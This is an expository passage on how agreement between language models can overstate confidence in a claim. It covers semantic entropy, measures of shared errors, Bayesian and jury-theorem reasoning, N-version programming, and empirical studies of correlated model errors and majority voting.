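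The score depends heavily on how the outputs are grouped. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) warns that merging distinct meanings can make the score too low, while splitting paraphrases can make it too high. In the example, wrongly merging the groups of 7 and 2 lowers the entropy from 1.16 bits to 0.47. Splitting the group of 7 into 4 and 3 because of a difference in phrasing raises it to 1.85.

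It isn't always clear which answers belong in the same group. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998, and the program put these answers in separate groups and flagged the model as uncertain. The difference hardly matters for that question, but if the question were when a legal duty begins, it might determine whether a company has broken the law. Someone therefore has to choose the level of detail before grouping the answers.

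Ten answers may also miss some of the meanings a model could produce. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared scores from small samples with a reference score based on 100 answers, and found that the small-sample scores were too low on average. They borrowed a correction that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. One version multiplies the number of groups by n / (n − f), where n is the number of answers and f is the number of groups with a single member. For the 7–2–1 split, this gives 3 × 10/9, or about 3.3 meanings. If the ten answers instead formed five groups, four of them with a single member, the estimate would be more than eight.

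Farquhar and colleagues tested models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for an entropy computed from the exact wording. The models are older and mostly small, and the questions covered trivia, life sciences and school mathematics, so the figures don't transfer to legal text.

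All ten answers in that method come from one model and one prompt. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of such methods, contrasts this approach with SAC3, a 2023 check by Zhang and colleagues that also varies the model and the wording of the question. A user could compute semantic entropy over answers from several models, but the result would depend on how many answers each model contributed. If seven come from model A and three from model B, a 7 to 3 split may mean that each model gave the same answer every time but the two models disagree.

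### What agreement cannot reveal

None of these calculations uses the truth of a claim. In the 100-claim example, each claim is either supported or unsupported, so exactly one model is right on each of the eight disputed claims. Those eight add four percentage points to the models' average accuracy. If both models are also right on all 92 agreed claims, the average is 96%, and it can't be higher. If both are wrong on all 92, it is 4%. In general, for yes/no claims:

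average accuracy = 1 − (disagreement rate / 2) − (shared error rate)

Comparing outputs shows how often they disagree, but not how often they share an error. The 92 matches could include 0, 3 or 30 shared errors, which would make the average accuracy 96%, 93% or 66%, respectively. The table of verdicts, kappa and AC1 would be the same in all three cases.

Semantic entropy has the same limit, since ten identical answers give 0 bits whether they are true or false. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method targets only errors that change from run to run.

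### Agreement when both models are wrong

To find the shared error rate, someone has to independently establish the right answers to a sample of questions, then compare the models' wrong answers. Even then, overall agreement is a poor guide because it rises with accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, while two with 50% accuracy will agree on at least 25%.

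Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore set aside every question that at least one of the two models answered correctly. Among the questions that both got wrong, they measured how often the wrong answers coincided:

agreement given error = questions with the same wrong answer / questions both got wrong

Suppose the correct limit for registering a holiday let is 30 days and two models give wrong answers. The question counts as a match if both answers are 60 days, but not if one is 60 and the other is 90.

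This measure is useless for yes/no claims, because two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer, so the result is always 100%. For these claims, it is more useful to compare how often both models are wrong with what their separate error rates predict. In the earlier case of three shared errors, if each model is also wrong on four of the eight disputed claims, each has seven errors in 100. Independent models would then share 0.07 × 0.07 × 100, or about half an error, so three is roughly six times the expected number. *Error consistency*, a coefficient that Goel, Strüber and colleagues build on, has the same form as kappa, with Pₒ as the share of claims on which both models are right or both are wrong, and Pₑ calculated from their two accuracies. It is 0.39 here. If the models shared no errors and each made four separate ones, it would be −0.04.

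Sorting the shared errors by direction also helps. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), which tested four models on the world's writing systems, found 172 yes/no items that all four got wrong. It separated the wrong yes answers from the wrong no answers. In a check of a government report, a shared wrong yes would mean that every model accepted an unsupported claim, which is more dangerous than every model flagging a sound one.

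### What counts as chance?

Two models that both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly can pick the same wrong option by luck. The simplest baseline treats all wrong options as equally likely, so the chance of a match is 1/(k − 1) for a question with k options. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, used this baseline to compare 37 models. Kim and colleagues also used it, and it came to 1/3 for one set of four-option questions and 0.127 for another set with up to ten options. Nearly all the pairs of models they compared matched more often than the baseline.

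But wrong options are rarely equally likely. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions 1,200 times each, without the passages the questions referred to. On three of them, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Models can also favour some positions in the list over others, whatever options they contain. In a test by Ding, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini picked option D only about 15% of the time, even after the options were shuffled.

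Habits of favoring certain answer letters can make chance agreement look like a shared mistake. For example, two models might both be wrong on ten questions whose correct answers are all B or D, with each model answering C on eight and A on two. Even if nothing links their choices on any particular question, they should match 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Against a baseline of 1/3, seven matches out of ten would look like strong evidence of a shared mistake, but their letter habits alone would produce about that many.

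A *permutation test* takes account of this. The researcher lists the questions both models got wrong, with each model's wrong answer, and counts the matches. A program then shuffles one model's wrong answers among those questions and counts again. Shuffling preserves how often each model gives each letter but removes any link between the two models' answers to the same question. The average match rate over thousands of shuffles is the chance baseline. The p-value is the share of shuffles with at least as many matches as the real data.

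Ding used a test of this kind on GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were both wrong on 15 of 46 science questions. They gave the same wrong answer on 10 of the 15, a rate of 0.67 against a baseline of 0.31 (p = 0.003). Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-4.1 matched on 6 of their 12 joint errors, a rate of 0.50 against a baseline of 0.27 (p = 0.07), but 12 joint errors are too few to be conclusive. Accurate models produce few joint errors, so a useful test needs many questions.

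The permutation test still doesn't account for a particular question having a very tempting wrong option, which two models may both choose without having anything special in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate this effect from other models' answers. They had 38 models answer each question five times. For each pair, they set the baseline from how often the remaining 36 models' wrong answers coincided on the same question.

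They also changed the measure to how often both models give the same wrong answer, among pairings of answers in which at least one model is wrong. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both would be wrong in 0.04/0.36, or 11%, of those pairings. If two wrong answers from other models match 40% of the time, the expected rate is 0.11 × 0.4, or about 4.4%, and any excess is specific to the pair.

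This baseline is right for choosing which two models to put on a panel but less suitable for deciding whether to trust the panel, because a mistake that every model tends to make is included in the baseline and so excluded from the score. If all models repeated the same false statement about an act, for example, their agreement would count as ordinary. The plain rate of shared errors is safer to report when judging whether to trust the panel.

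The baseline is harder to set for open-ended answers, which are common in governance text. A model can invent any number of titles for a report that doesn't exist, so 1/(k − 1) is practically zero. Shuffling doesn't help either, because false titles given for different questions will almost never match. The only realistic comparison is with other models' answers to the same question.

Classification avoids this problem because it uses a fixed set of labels. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) applies two measures to models that label political speech. The first is the Jaccard overlap of two models' errors, which shows how far they mislabel the same passages. The second is agreement given error, which shows how often they give the same wrong label when both are wrong. If each model mislabels 20 passages and 10 of these are the same, they mislabel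 30 passages between them, so the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. If they chose the same wrong label on 8 of the 10 shared passages, agreement given error is 0.8.

Both depend on a correct answer key. Bradley found seven questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

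## How much should agreement raise confidence in a claim?

How much agreement should raise confidence in a claim depends on how often the models would agree if the claim were false. For example, the holiday-lets memo includes the claim that the Housing Act requires owners to register lets of under 30 days. Suppose a claim like this appears in any one model's output with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Its appearance in one output then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, meaning it is 4.5 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. These rates are invented, but anyone who has tested a model on similar claims with known answers can substitute their own.

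### Three models, with and without a common source

Bayes' rule turns a likelihood ratio into a degree of confidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A reader who starts at 50% has prior odds of 1. One assertion raises the odds to 4.5, or a probability of 4.5/5.5 (82%).

If three independent models all assert the claim, their probabilities multiply:

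P(all three assert it | true) = 0.9³ = 0.729

P(all three assert it | false) = 0.2³ = 0.008

The likelihood ratio is 0.729/0.008, or about 91, and the reader's confidence rises from 50% to 98.9%.

Now suppose the models have a source in common, such as an old guidance page that was in the training text of all three. On 10% of false claims, this source makes all three assert the claim. Each model still asserts 20% of false claims overall, so its other errors must be rarer than before. If q is the probability that a model asserts a false claim when the source plays no part, then

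0.1 + 0.9q = 0.2, so q = 0.111

P(all three assert it | false) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ = 0.1012

The probability of agreement on a true claim is still 0.729, so the likelihood ratio falls from 91 to 0.729/0.1012, or about 7.2. The reader who started at 50% confidence now reaches 88%. Each model is as accurate as before, so testing the models one at a time would not reveal the difference.

| Confidence before asking | After one model asserts it | After three independent models | After three models with a common source |
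|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.3% | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| 50% | 81.8% | 98.9% | 87.8% |
| 90% | 97.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

A reader who has already found several invented citations in a report might start by giving another citation in it a 10% chance of being real. If the models on the panel share a common source, that citation is still more likely false than true even when they all agree on it.

Adding more models of the same kind does not remove the errors they share. With three models, the probability that all of them include a false claim is 0.1012, and adding models can't bring it below 0.1, because an error in their shared source affects all of them. Since the probability that they all include a true claim is at most 1, the likelihood ratio of a unanimous panel can't exceed 1/0.1 = 10, which would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 91%. In this example the ratio falls as the panel grows,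 from 7.2 with three models to 5.9 with five and 3.5 with ten, because a larger panel is more likely to contain at least one model that omits a true claim.

Oddly, the calculation gives a slightly higher likelihood ratio when exactly two of the three models assert the claim (8.2) than when all three do, because a single dissent proves that the source was not influencing the models. Real sources mislead some models and not others, so in practice a dissent is much weaker evidence of this. A more realistic calculation has to let models misread what they share, and the literature on juries contains one.

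### Juries that see the same evidence

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that choose between two answers by majority vote. If every voter has the same probability p of being right, p is greater than 1/2, and the votes are independent given the right answer, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. When p is 0.6, the majority is right 64.8% of the time in a group of three, 75.3% in a group of 11, and about 98% in a group of 101.

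Each assumption matters. If p is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time. If the voters differ in ability, a larger group can do worse than its best member. For example, if one model is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right only 79% of the time. The theorem also assumes that one answer is correct whatever the group decides, which may not be true of a recommendation.

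Independence is the assumption that fails most often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that even a secret ballot doesn't make votes independent, because voters who have heard the same witness, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room still tend to make the same errors.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, analyze juries whose members have only their shared evidence to go on. In their example, we know that a defendant is guilty and then learn that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty". The obvious inference is that the evidence is misleading, so the eleventh juror will probably vote the same way. Under Condorcet's assumptions, however, the first ten votes would give no information about the eleventh.

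In their model, the truth affects the evidence and the evidence affects the votes. Each juror has a better than even chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would, and the jurors' misreadings are independent. A large jury therefore almost certainly reaches the ideal reading. But even an ideal observer would be wrong if, say, the wind had blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches but cannot exceed the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

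Suppose the evidence points the right way 90% of the time and each model reads it correctly 80% of the time. One model is then right 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, since it can also be right by misreading misleading evidence. A majority of three is right 82% of the time and a majority of 11 is right 89% of the time, but no panel, however large, can exceed 90%. A majority of 11 fully independent models, each right 74% of the time, would be right 96% of the time.

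Unanimity has a similar limit. Dietrich and List show that confidence after a unanimous vote approaches the confidence that a perfect reading of the evidence would justify. With the same numbers and a 50% starting point, a unanimous panel of three gives 88.8% confidence, and the limit is 90%. If a court required 95% confidence to convict, even a unanimous jury of ten million would not be enough, as Dietrich and List point out for cases like this.

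In the same way, a larger panel reading a superseded version of the Housing Act only becomes more certain of what that version says.

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters err independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the tension between these assumptions fundamental and says that both almost never hold together. Within a fixed set of shared circumstances, the voters' remaining errors may well be independent, but some circumstances are misleading, and in those each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. When the circumstances are not held fixed, voters are more likely to be right than wrong on average, but their errors are no longer independent.

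Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) accept that some questions mislead most voters. They assume only that such questions are no more common than questions that help voters to the same degree. For example, questions on which each voter is right 30% of the time must be no more common than those on which each is right 70% of the time. Under that assumption, larger groups are still better than smaller ones, but they remain fallible. Adding models can probably do no more than this, and only if the assumption holds for the questions being asked, which a user would have to test.

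### How many independent models is a panel worth?

A common shortcut expresses correlation as a loss of panel members. If n models have the same pairwise correlation r, the effective number of models is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five models with an average pairwise correlation of r = 0.6 count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent models. Ten count as about 1.6, and the count can't exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7, however many models are added.

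The formula comes from the variance of an average. If several people each estimate how many flats in a city are holiday lets, and their errors are independent and equally variable, the variance of the average is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one estimate. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance is larger:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Setting this equal to σ²/m and solving for m gives the effective number, which is how many independent estimates would have an average that varies as much as this one. It does not measure how far the average is from the truth. If all the estimates are 2,000 flats too high because they come from the same faulty register, their average is also 2,000 too high, whatever m is.

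The formula also requires the correlation between the models' errors, calculated separately for true and false claims. Suppose independent models with the rates used earlier, 0.9 and 0.2, judge a long list of claims, half of them true. The correlation between any two models' verdicts across the whole list is 0.49, because both tend to assert true claims and reject false ones. Anyone who put 0.49 into the formula would conclude that five independent models count as only 1.7.

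Even with the right correlation, the effective number of models can't replace the Bayesian calculation. In the common-source example, the correlation between two models on false claims is 0.44, so three models count as about 1.6. Raising the single-model likelihood ratio of 4.5 to the power of 1.6 gives about 11, but the correct ratio is 7.2. For ten models, this shortcut gives about 20, but the correct ratio is 3.5. The shortcut fails because unanimous error depends on how often *all* the models are wrong together, which correlations between pairs don't determine. The effective number is still useful as a warning that five models may count as fewer than two independent ones.

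### Separately written programs

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority output. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) dates the technique to 1978 and reports that people have begun to experiment with it again because language models have made code much cheaper to produce.

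Early uses of multi-version programming included the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, according to Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Two programs ran on different processors, and a difference above a set threshold disconnected the system so that backup procedures could take over. Some engineers also proposed testing software by running two versions on many inputs and treating an output as correct whenever the versions agreed. Two earlier experiments had used this method, so they could have missed any error that both versions made.

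The case for the method rested on independent failures. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that even programs whose authors never communicate will not generally fail independently. They describe the difficulty of each input x by θ(x), the proportion of all the programs that programmers might have written that would fail on x. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

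P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If some inputs are harder than others, two randomly chosen programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The difference equals the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if all inputs that come up in use are equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, 60%. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, so if the results were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26%, although neither coin affects the other. The proof concerns the average over many possible pairs of programs, and a particular pair may still fail on completely different inputs.

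The excess is only one percentage point for the coins, but it can matter much more when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and nearly all inputs cause no failures in any program. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Under the pattern of difficulty they assumed, reaching that rate takes 17 versions. In another calculation, the majority is most reliable with seven versions and gets worse as more are added, because a few inputs make more than half of all programs fail. On those inputs, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong, as in Condorcet's theorem when p is below 1/2. Eckhardt and Lee chose these patterns of difficulty for illustration because they had almost no data.

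Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program from one specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on a million further inputs and checked their outputs against those of a separate, heavily tested program.

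Six of the versions never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst was right on 99.0%. If versions with these failure rates failed independently, two or more would fail on the same input about 130 times in a million. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight versions failed at once. The number of shared failures was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

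The shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' understanding. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle they form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of their programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. This mistake caused 71 to 206 failures per program, but more than one program failed on the same input only eight times. So a misconception shared by several programmers doesn't always make their programs fail on the same inputs.

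Recruiting at two universities did not prevent shared faults. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved versions from both. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a version that shared several faults with others. When asked which parts of the task were hardest, the students gave strikingly similar answers, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation but doesn't prove it.

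The experiment counted a joint failure whenever two versions were both wrong on the same input, and it counted a version as wrong if any of its 241 results was incorrect. Two versions could therefore fail together while giving different outputs. The 1,255 joint failures are evidence against independence, but they may include errors that a comparison or vote would have caught.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one program they had tested, whose versions were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it doesn't work. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*,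 Butler and Finelli argue that when software has to be extremely reliable, no experiment can establish that versions fail independently, so engineers can't simply assume it.

The experiment is good evidence that people working separately can still make the same errors, but results from 27 programs written by students can't show how strongly language models' errors are correlated. Researchers have to measure that directly.

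### What counts as varied evidence?

Philosophers of science have long argued about what makes one check different enough from another to add support. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins considered how to trust simplified models of animal populations that all contain false assumptions. He proposed looking for results that several models produce despite different simplifications, because "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to many kinds of research under the name robustness analysis. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen list triangulation among the practices it covers.

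Wimsatt's argument is another form of the calculation that began this section's example, which assumed independence. If each of n methods misleads with probability p₀, and their failures are independent, all n mislead with probability p₀ⁿ. Three such methods that each mislead 20% of the time will all mislead at once 0.8% of the time. Each added method reduces this risk because p₀ is less than 1.

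Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that Levins's procedure rules out independence. Levins wanted the models to share a biological assumption so that scientists could trace the result to it. But once one model produces the result, another with the same core assumption becomes more likely to produce it too. Orzack and Sober also doubted that agreement between models could confirm anything about nature without new observations. The first objection applies directly to language models that learned from much of the same text. The second is weaker when a model's output depends on a real record, because the output then carries some information about that record, however indirectly.

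Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann went further in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) and showed that varied evidence can confirm *less* than repeated evidence. Their case depends on not knowing whether a source is reliable. Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case it always gives the right answer. Otherwise it says "yes" at random 20% of the time, whatever the truth. If one instrument says "yes" twice, the probabilities are

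true claim: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.232

false claim: 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032

If one instrument returns "yes" twice, the likelihood ratio is 7.25. If two separate instruments each return "yes" once, each contributes a ratio of 0.36/0.16 = 2.25, for a combined ratio of 2.25², or about 5.1. Two results from the same instrument are stronger evidence here because an unreliable instrument would rarely return "yes" twice, so the second "yes" also raises confidence in the first.

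This result holds only if an unreliable source guesses afresh each time, so it does not show that repeated runs of one language model are better than a panel of different models. If an unreliable instrument repeats its first answer, the second "yes" adds nothing, and the ratio stays at 2.25. A model that has learned a false registration limit behaves more like an instrument that repeats itself.

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach argues that independence is the wrong thing to look for. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water and wondered whether something peculiar to pollen caused the motion. He then saw the same motion in powdered minerals. The two experiments were far from independent, because both suspended particles in water under similar conditions,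 and a flaw in that method could have spoiled both. But the second result ruled out living matter as the explanation.

On Schupbach's account, a new test adds support for a hypothesis if its result is likely under that hypothesis and unlikely under a rival explanation that the earlier tests left open. The number of tests matters much less than which rivals they eliminate.

In the common-source example, the reader is 88% confident after three models assert the claim about registration, and nearly all the remaining doubt is about the common source. If a fourth model with the same source also asserts the claim, confidence falls slightly, to 87%. But if the claim is supported by a check with the same 0.9 and 0.2 rates whose errors are unrelated to that source, the ratio of 7.2 is multiplied by 4.5 and confidence rises to 97%.

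In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein describes someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. By Schupbach's standard, a second copy does eliminate one rival explanation, a smudge or printing fault in the first, but it doesn't eliminate the possibility that the reporter was wrong. Similarly, repeated runs of one model don't eliminate the possibility that the model is wrong.

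Harris (2025) notes in *Robustness Reexamined* that Schupbach's conditions guarantee some increase in confidence but don't determine how much. She accepts his account for experiments like those on Brownian motion but argues that it doesn't work for many comparisons of scientific models, particularly when the models make incompatible assumptions about the same system. Suppose two epidemiological models both predict that a measure will eradicate a disease. Even if the measure will eradicate the disease, that alone can't explain the predictions. The explanation must also include that both models are good enough to get the answer right other than by luck. Harris compares this to news reporting, where an event explains a report only if the reporting process worked properly.

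The same condition applies to language models. If three models output "30 days", the wording of the Housing Act explains their agreement only if the figure came from the act, directly or through accurate summaries.

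## How often do different models make the same mistake?

The holiday-lets example used an invented rate, with a common source misleading all three models on 10% of false claims. Researchers have measured real rates, but almost entirely on general test questions rather than governance text. In the largest study, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% to 60% of the time, far more often than expected by chance. But in a small test on exam questions, a panel of three models caught 19 of 21 errors.

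### Shared wrong answers

Kim and colleagues used data from two public leaderboards that record different models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard provided answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. Stanford's Helm provided answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options. When two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. On Helm, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% expected by chance.

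Some pairs made the same mistake much more often. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which were about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models.

Models shared more wrong answers if they had the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. The regression on the Helm data gives a rate of 60% for two models of average accuracy from different developers, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer adds only two percentage points.

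Part of this rise may come from the questions rather than the models. An accurate model gets the easy questions right, so the ones it misses are more likely to have a very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for differences in question difficulty. The question-specific baseline that Tieman and Markou use would remove much of this effect, though the plain rate is still what matters to someone relying on a panel.

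Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, a task closer to sorting public comments than a quiz is. People rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs, and the researchers compared how each model's ratings differed from the human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these differences was about 0.65. This probably overstates the models' shared mistakes, because any error in a human rating counts as the same error by every model.

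A simulated job market also used the résumé ratings. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. If the firms' ratings were independent, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got no interview, though some may have been unsuitable for the job.

### Models from 2026

The most recent models in the résumé test dated from late 2024. Newer models are more accurate, but several tests suggest they still share many of their remaining errors.

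*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that pick the better of two answers. On RewardBench, a standard set of such pairs, a panel of one GPT, one Claude and one Grok model averaged 92% accuracy, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If each judge is wrong on 8% of the pairs, this correlation means that when one judge is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if the judges were independent. By the formula for the effective number of models, the three judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones.

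Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between different Gemini models. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, shared fewer errors with the leading models than the leading models shared with each other, but they were also less accurate. A mixed panel of 11 judges was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

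Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a pool gets the same question wrong, in which case no vote among them can produce the right answer. The pool had 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%, so here too those correlations did not determine how often all the models failed together. Because only 17 problems defeated every model, the 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. The models may also have given different wrong answers to some of these problems, in which case comparing the answers would still have revealed a disagreement.

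Chen also tested 15 models on an easier mix of questions. The average error correlation was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different developers. At least one model was right on 96.7% of the questions, while the best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 92.3%. Chen tried four programs that predict from the question which model to trust, but none reliably beat using Opus every time.

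*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found for accurate models. It gave each model a deviation score on each of 62 tasks. The scores of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, were almost uncorrelated (0.12), while those of a group of weaker models were strongly correlated (0.90 on average). But a deviation score measures the size of an error, not its content, so two models can have the same score while making different mistakes.

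### Does voting make answers more accurate?

If models share most of their errors, a majority vote should improve their answers very little. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested this on five open-weight models: Google's Gemma-3-4B, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. The team used questions with two possible answers: 100 factual questions from BoolQ, 100 commonsense questions from Com2Sense, 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and 100 forecasting questions about events after the models' training cutoffs. It collected 25 answers per question from each model at each of two temperatures.

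The team compared five voting rules. The simplest is a majority vote. Two others use each model's reported confidence: one takes the most confident answer, and the other gives confident answers more weight. A fourth gives more weight to answers that the model predicts will be popular. The fifth, the "surprisingly popular" rule, picks the answer that gets more votes than the models predicted.

No rule consistently beat a single answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers at the higher temperature on two of the four sets.

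| Model | BoolQ, one answer | BoolQ, majority of 25 | HLE, one answer | HLE, majority of 25 | HLE, "surprisingly popular" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1 | 61.0 | 27.3 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 74.0 | 79.9 | 10.1 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 80.1 | 80.0 | 11.7 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8 | 77.0 | 28.2 | 25.1 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9 | 69.9 | 21.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 |

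On BoolQ, the majority vote helped two models and made almost no difference to the other three. But with only 100 questions, a real gain of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. The 95% interval for GPT-oss-20B's majority score, for example, runs from 72% to 88%.

On HLE, all five models scored far below 50%. HLE's developers discarded candidate questions that leading models could answer, so the low scores partly reflect how the questions were chosen. Condorcet's theorem already implies that voting can't help when most answers to a question are wrong. On the forecasting questions, every rule stayed close to 50%. This suggests that the models had no hidden knowledge for a vote to extract, but it is weak evidence about shared errors, because the models may have been guessing.

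The Com2Sense results seem more likely to reflect a scoring fault than a real effect. GPT-oss-120B was right in 65.0% of single answers but only 41.2% of majority votes, and two other models show similar drops. If both figures are correct, at least 40% of its answers were right on the questions where the majority was wrong. Majorities that narrow should often have changed between the two temperatures, but across the models tested on Com2Sense they changed in only 1.5% of cases.

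The "surprisingly popular" rule is meant for questions on which most people are wrong but a few know better. Suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% say yes, while the 20% who know that it is Harrisburg say no. Those who are wrong expect nearly everyone to agree with them, and those who are right also expect most people to say yes. On average, the group predicts that 92% will say yes. Only 80% do, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and the rule picks it.

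The rule depends on a minority who know the answer and know that others don't. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no reliable sign of such a minority among the models. On HLE, doing the opposite of what the rule recommended gave 80% accuracy, and on the other sets it did no better than chance. In an appendix, they claim that the rule brings large gains on HLE, but the figures for individual models don't support that, since the rule changed accuracy by between −5 and +4 points compared with a single answer.

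The researchers also had models read 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and choose A, B, C or D after each one. No choice was right or wrong. If the models had nothing in common, their choices would match only by chance, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, reached 0.35 for some pairs. Kappa accounts for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared tendency to pick C can't explain this. The models tended to make the same choice for the same string. Two models can therefore agree when neither has any relevant information, which might also happen when they are asked about a local by-law that neither has seen.

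Models can also agree on wrong answers when they have no options to choose from. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested models on 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. When several models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. This is strong evidence of shared error, because two models would rarely produce the same wrong number by chance.

*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes similar tests, reaches the same conclusion, and is probably the published version of this preprint. It also suggests using agreement between models only as a warning that a question needs further checking, not as proof that an answer is true.

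### Repeated runs of one model

Ding used 265,000 GPT-4.1 answers that students in a graduate course had collected to test whether a model is more likely to be right when its repeated answers agree. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

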